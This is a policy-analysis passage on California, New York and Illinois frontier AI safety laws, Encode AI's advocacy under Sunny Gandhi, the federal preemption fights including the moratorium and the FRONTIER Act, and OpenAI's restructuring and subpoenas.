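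Now suppose that thieves copy the model's weights in March 2028. The company owes no incident report to any of the three states, because nobody has been hurt. New York's June 2025 bill would probably have required it to report the theft within 72 hours. Two weeks later, somebody uses the stolen copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The company must now report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this has happened, and to California within 15 days of discovering it. If other patients are in immediate danger, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

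If the company did not report the death, and this was its first violation under each of the three laws, the penalties could total $3 million, or 0.5% of its yearly revenue. If its revenue were $400 million instead, it would still have to report the death, but it would not need a framework or an auditor, and none of the laws would fine it for failing to report.

### How much of this was Gandhi's work?

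TIME's profile credits Gandhi with leading the state campaigns but does not make clear which provisions he negotiated. Encode's July 2025 press release on SB 53 quotes Revanur and Calvin, but not Gandhi. Judging by their jobs, Gandhi probably worked more on the politics of these campaigns and Calvin more on the legal text.

In September 2025, Encode AI and 22 other organisations wrote to Newsom that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new and should not repeat the mistake. Gandhi had made much the same argument to legislators about Facebook in July 2024. The letter names no individual authors, so it is impossible to tell whether he wrote it.

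The comparison with social media is good politics, but SB 53 is a poor example of the law that social media lacked. The letter suggests that such a law could have let whistleblowers like Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee, speak out years earlier. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the law or a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A social media law with that threshold would have missed most of the gradual harm to teenagers that the letter describes.

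### Do the laws require anything new?

The best evidence that the laws require little comes from their supporters. Encode promoted SB 53 as a way to write existing promises into law. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote to legislators that it would "formalize practices" that the company and many others already followed. The committee's analysis shows that the bill set no particular safety standard and required companies only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

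Anthropic answered that voluntary practices may not last. As models become more powerful, companies could have more reason to cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with rivals, and a law stops them from gaining an advantage that way. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory. A company now risks a fine if it publishes a framework and ignores it, or if it misleads the public about its compliance.

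The argument works less well for the content of the promises. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons. If a new model gives such help, the company can rewrite the framework. All three laws give it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could arguably release the model first and explain later. The public would learn that the company had abandoned its promise, and the embarrassment might be enough to deter it from doing so. But none of the three laws bans a release that poses an unreasonable risk, which SB 1047 and New York's June bill would have done.

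The first official evidence of how SB 53 works in practice will be California's yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, which are due from 1 January 2027. The summaries will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which company had which problem.

### Cost and differences between states

Business groups made the opposite complaint, that the laws demand too much. In their letter on SB 53, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also argued that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. Both complaints are overstated. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, with $1 million as the maximum, and a company can amend its incident report later. The audit is a more substantial cost, but Illinois imposes it only on companies with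 more than $500 million in revenue.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. For now, this is more accurate than Levi and colleagues' description of them as part of an "emerging patchwork". Companies can handle most of the remaining differences by following the strictest rule, such as reporting every incident within 72 hours. Anthropic told California legislators that it would prefer federal rules, and all three laws allow companies to meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard if the state approves one. Illinois will accept only a standard that includes comparable audits.

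The three states' laws are consistent because New York gave up the strongest parts of its bill. That consistency could easily end, since nothing requires a fourth state to copy them.

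## Why does he oppose federal limits on state AI laws, and what does he say about industry pressure?

Gandhi objects to Congress cancelling state AI laws without putting a federal standard in their place, though he does not oppose federal preemption as such. He told TIME in 2026 that anyone who wants to stop states from regulating AI must accept that "Congress must regulate AI systems first".

He held much the same view two years earlier. When Gandhi told the House Democrats to write a federal law of their own, he added that "the mechanism of federal preemption exists precisely for this purpose". His Tech Policy Press biography says he has also worked on federal AI policy, coordinating campaigns to authorise and fund a US AI Safety Institute.

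His 2026 statement is vaguer than his 2024 one. In 2024 he wanted a federal law aimed at the risks SB 1047 covered. In 2026 he asked only that Congress regulate "AI systems", without saying how strictly or whether states could still add their own rules. Lawyers call a federal standard a floor if states may go beyond it and a ceiling if they may not. This distinction hardly mattered in 2025, because Congress was offering no standard.

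### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that single out AI. Supporters had a tactical reason for using a budget bill. As Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where opponents can usually force a 60-vote threshold for other bills. Everything in a budget bill must concern the budget, so the moratorium's Senate backers tied it to $500 million of new broadband funding for states. According to Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, they also cut it to five years, added exceptions and renamed it a "temporary pause".

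Encode and three child-safety and youth groups led more than 140 organisations in a letter against the plan. Encode (2025) warned in a press release on 28 June that a state taking any of the new money would risk its whole share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme.

A second letter, dated 30 June, attacked a compromise between Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. The compromise exempted child-safety laws, among others, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The letter argued that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design, so the exemption would protect very little. Its example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from voice cloning. Senator Maria Cantwell's office quoted the letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* when she filed an amendment to remove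 the provision. Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

TIME reports that more than 170 organisations signed this second letter. The version Cantwell quoted gave the number as "over 130", so others probably signed later.

Encode says on its home page that it built and still runs the coalition that defeated the moratorium. The letters support this claim for advocacy groups, but other opponents had more power. Morrison Foerster (2025) reported that 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress against the ban, and Encode welcomed a similar letter from 260 state lawmakers of both parties in a press release. These officials were defending their own authority and did not need an advocacy group to alert them to the threat. The best evidence for Encode's influence is Blackburn's change of mind, since Encode's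 letter addressed her state's law directly, though Tennessee's music industry also had strong reasons to raise the same point.

The 99 to 1 vote also makes the victory look more complete than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, and he had not given up on preemption. Gandhi's part is hard to isolate because Billen spoke for Encode in both press releases.

### The defence bill and the executive order

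Republicans tried again within five months. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language for the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. President Trump publicly demanded "one Federal Standard". Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* records that the attempt failed.

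Encode deserves less of the credit. Another group, Demand Progress, organised a letter from more than 250 organisations. The Senate's rules mattered too. Bullock calculated that outside a budget bill, Republicans would need votes from seven Democratic senators and had little to offer them.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

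### When Congress offered a standard

In June 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules in exchange for it. OpenAI published a plan it called "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the company wanted Congress to write the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempt the states.

That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a ban only on state rules for developing models, so states could still regulate how people use them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that, in return, large developers would face federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and independent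 checks. State attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government.

The draft was much closer to Gandhi's condition than the moratorium had been, but it still drew opposition from industry, labour and civil society. In *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), Demand Progress conceded that parts of the draft were worth having but said Congress could pass those parts on their own. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt yet but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the preemption was broad enough to override a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

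Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In some ways it is tougher than the state laws. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), so a 30-day violation could cost a company $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. The bill would also have a federal official license the outside auditors, whom nobody licenses under the Illinois law. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and still preempts state safeguards.

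Read literally, Gandhi's condition would allow this bargain, since Congress would be regulating AI while preempting the states. He spoke to TIME about a month after the bill was introduced. Encode took a stricter position in a letter with Common Sense Media and three other groups. They welcomed federal action but said it must not come "at the expense of states' constitutional authority to protect their residents". That would seem to rule out any federal limit on how far state laws can go, however good the federal standard that came with it.

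A decent argument supports the stricter line. Illinois added an audit requirement that California had dropped, and a federal ceiling would prevent the next state from improving on Illinois's law. If Congress set a weak standard and then failed to update it, companies could keep citing it as a reason to do no more. A ban on state laws that actually expired after three years would reduce this danger, though opponents of the 2025 moratorium warned that temporary bans tend to become permanent.

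Congress has not settled the matter, so the three state laws stand for now. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI's larger dangers before the midterms. The Democrats won those elections, and on 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new Congress to want heavier regulation than Trump will sign, and hopes the threat of a veto will produce a lighter compromise. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the old Congress.

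### Is the patchwork a real problem?

Supporters of preemption have a serious case. Most of the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of 2025 came from state legislators. A developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so it may have to satisfy every state's rules. Frazier and Thierer argue that even modest duties, such as a special report for New York and an audit for Illinois, add up, and that small labs and startups feel the cost most. Large companies can afford fifty compliance teams, so a patchwork of state laws may protect them from new competitors.

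Supporters of the moratorium also object that the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for the whole country. In a letter backing the moratorium, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations argued that companies will build one national product that meets the strictest rules, so even states that choose not to regulate will get restricted products. Texans, for example, would be affected by California's laws even though they can't vote for its legislators. Finally, supporters fear that if American companies are slowed down, they will lose ground to China.

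The number of bills is poor evidence of a burden. Bullock points out that most will never become law and that most that do will require little of developers. The frontier laws also turned out better for small firms than Frazier and Thierer feared in June 2025, because the three states' definitions nearly match and most duties fall on large developers. The patchwork argument is stronger for the many state laws on hiring, chatbots and other uses of AI, which affect far more businesses and vary more. But the 2026 bills, unlike the moratorium, would mostly leave those laws in place.

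Gandhi can't easily answer concerns about California's influence, because his own case for SB 1047 depended on it. He argued then that companies can't afford to give up the California market, and if he was right, California can set rules for the whole country. The best reply is that Congress can take this power away whenever it agrees on a standard, and Gandhi accepts that it may. Bullock, who opposed the moratorium, also thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development.

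The argument about China depends on how much the laws slow companies down. Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents cost little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. A state that banned releases or required a licence could cause real delay, but none of the three laws does either. S&P Global (2025) reported an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion. Much of that sum was extra tax revenue from an AI productivity boom, so the estimate is reliable only if state laws would hold the boom back.

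Frazier and Thierer note that in the 1990s Congress overrode some state rules on telecommunications and internet taxes without replacing them, and that the internet flourished. This is a fair objection to Gandhi's condition as a general principle, since Congress sometimes has good reason to leave something unregulated. Bullock accepts the point but shows how narrow such decisions have been. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it stopped states from controlling "rates, routes, or services" but left their laws on pilots, luggage and airport zoning in place. The AI moratorium would have blocked almost every state law aimed at the technology.

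Frazier and Thierer also say that general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would have continued to apply to AI. But those laws mostly work after somebody has been harmed. They would not require a developer to explain in advance how it tests whether its models could help someone build biological weapons, the sort of duty Gandhi wants.

Bullock proposes that preemption should be only as broad as the federal policy that comes with it. For instance, a federal whistleblower law would replace state whistleblower laws for AI companies but leave state rules on self-driving cars in place. This is a more precise version of Gandhi's condition, and it would give Encode a clearer test for the next federal bill.

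### OpenAI's restructuring and the subpoenas

Encode's most direct conflict with a company was with OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later created a business that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was already suing over its change of purpose. Encode filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the case, supporting his attempt to stop the restructuring. It also helped lead a public campaign called Not For Private Gain. Encode says Gandhi was one of the leaders of this work.

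OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025. Under the version it completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and owns about a quarter of its shares. Encode says it "improved the outcome", which is a sensible description. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the legal power to block the deal, and OpenAI said it changed course after talking to them and hearing from civic leaders. Encode's campaign probably helped keep those officials' attention on the issue.

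OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and Calvin in 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to Calvin's home while he and his wife were having dinner, according to Qureshi (2026). Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, and accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had entered the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that it was reasonable to ask who was behind the group.

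Kwon's explanation justifies some of the questions. Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit, and a defendant may want to know whether its opponent is paying for supposedly independent support. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill outside the case. Whatever the company intended, a subpoena burdens an organisation with a handful of employees much more than it burdens OpenAI. The subpoena also seems to have backfired, because the story brought Encode more attention than it had ever had. Revanur then had to decide how hard to attack a company she would be negotiating with for years.

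### Can public opinion beat lobbyists?

When TIME asked how he competes with industry lobbyists, Gandhi said he had the easier job, because Encode's positions have "an incredible amount of public opinion" behind them. That claim was tested in 2026, after Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes strict AI rules, promised to keep Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, out of Congress. The network's donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put the network's fundraising at more than $75 million, while Qureshi gives $125 million, which may include pledges.

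Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and in June he narrowly lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan. Super PACs that favour regulation had spent more than $18 million supporting him. About $12 million of this came from Public First Action, a network that has received $20 million from Anthropic.

Calvin said afterwards that Leading the Future no longer frightened politicians. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the result a tactical defeat but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, answered, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Kovacevich has a point, since Bores lost even though he had more than twice as much outside money behind him as against him. But the race is weak evidence of whether voters punish support for AI regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act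 himself and wanted a moratorium on data centres.

In her interview with Qureshi, Revanur offered a more careful theory than Gandhi's. She thinks money works best on subjects that few voters follow, such as cryptocurrency, where a super PAC called Fairshake had about a 90% success rate in 2024, and that AI has become too prominent for this to work. Fairshake's success rate may overstate its influence, since a super PAC can improve its record by backing likely winners, but Revanur's distinction is useful and fits Encode's results. Public opposition helped to defeat the moratorium, which came to an open vote in the Senate. Lobbyists did better with the late amendments to SB 53, which few voters could have noticed, and popular support did not stop Newsom from vetoing SB 1047.

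Parts of the industry support some of what Encode wants. Encode refuses corporate donations, but it benefits when a network funded partly by Anthropic spends millions on candidates who share Encode's aims. Anthropic also supported SB 53. By the time of the Bores race, according to Politico, OpenAI was backing stronger safety measures in the states and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. This support helps Encode, but companies can have their own reasons for it. Regulation that a rich company can easily afford may be harder for a smaller rival, and OpenAI's plan for a federal law would also have stopped states from requiring more.
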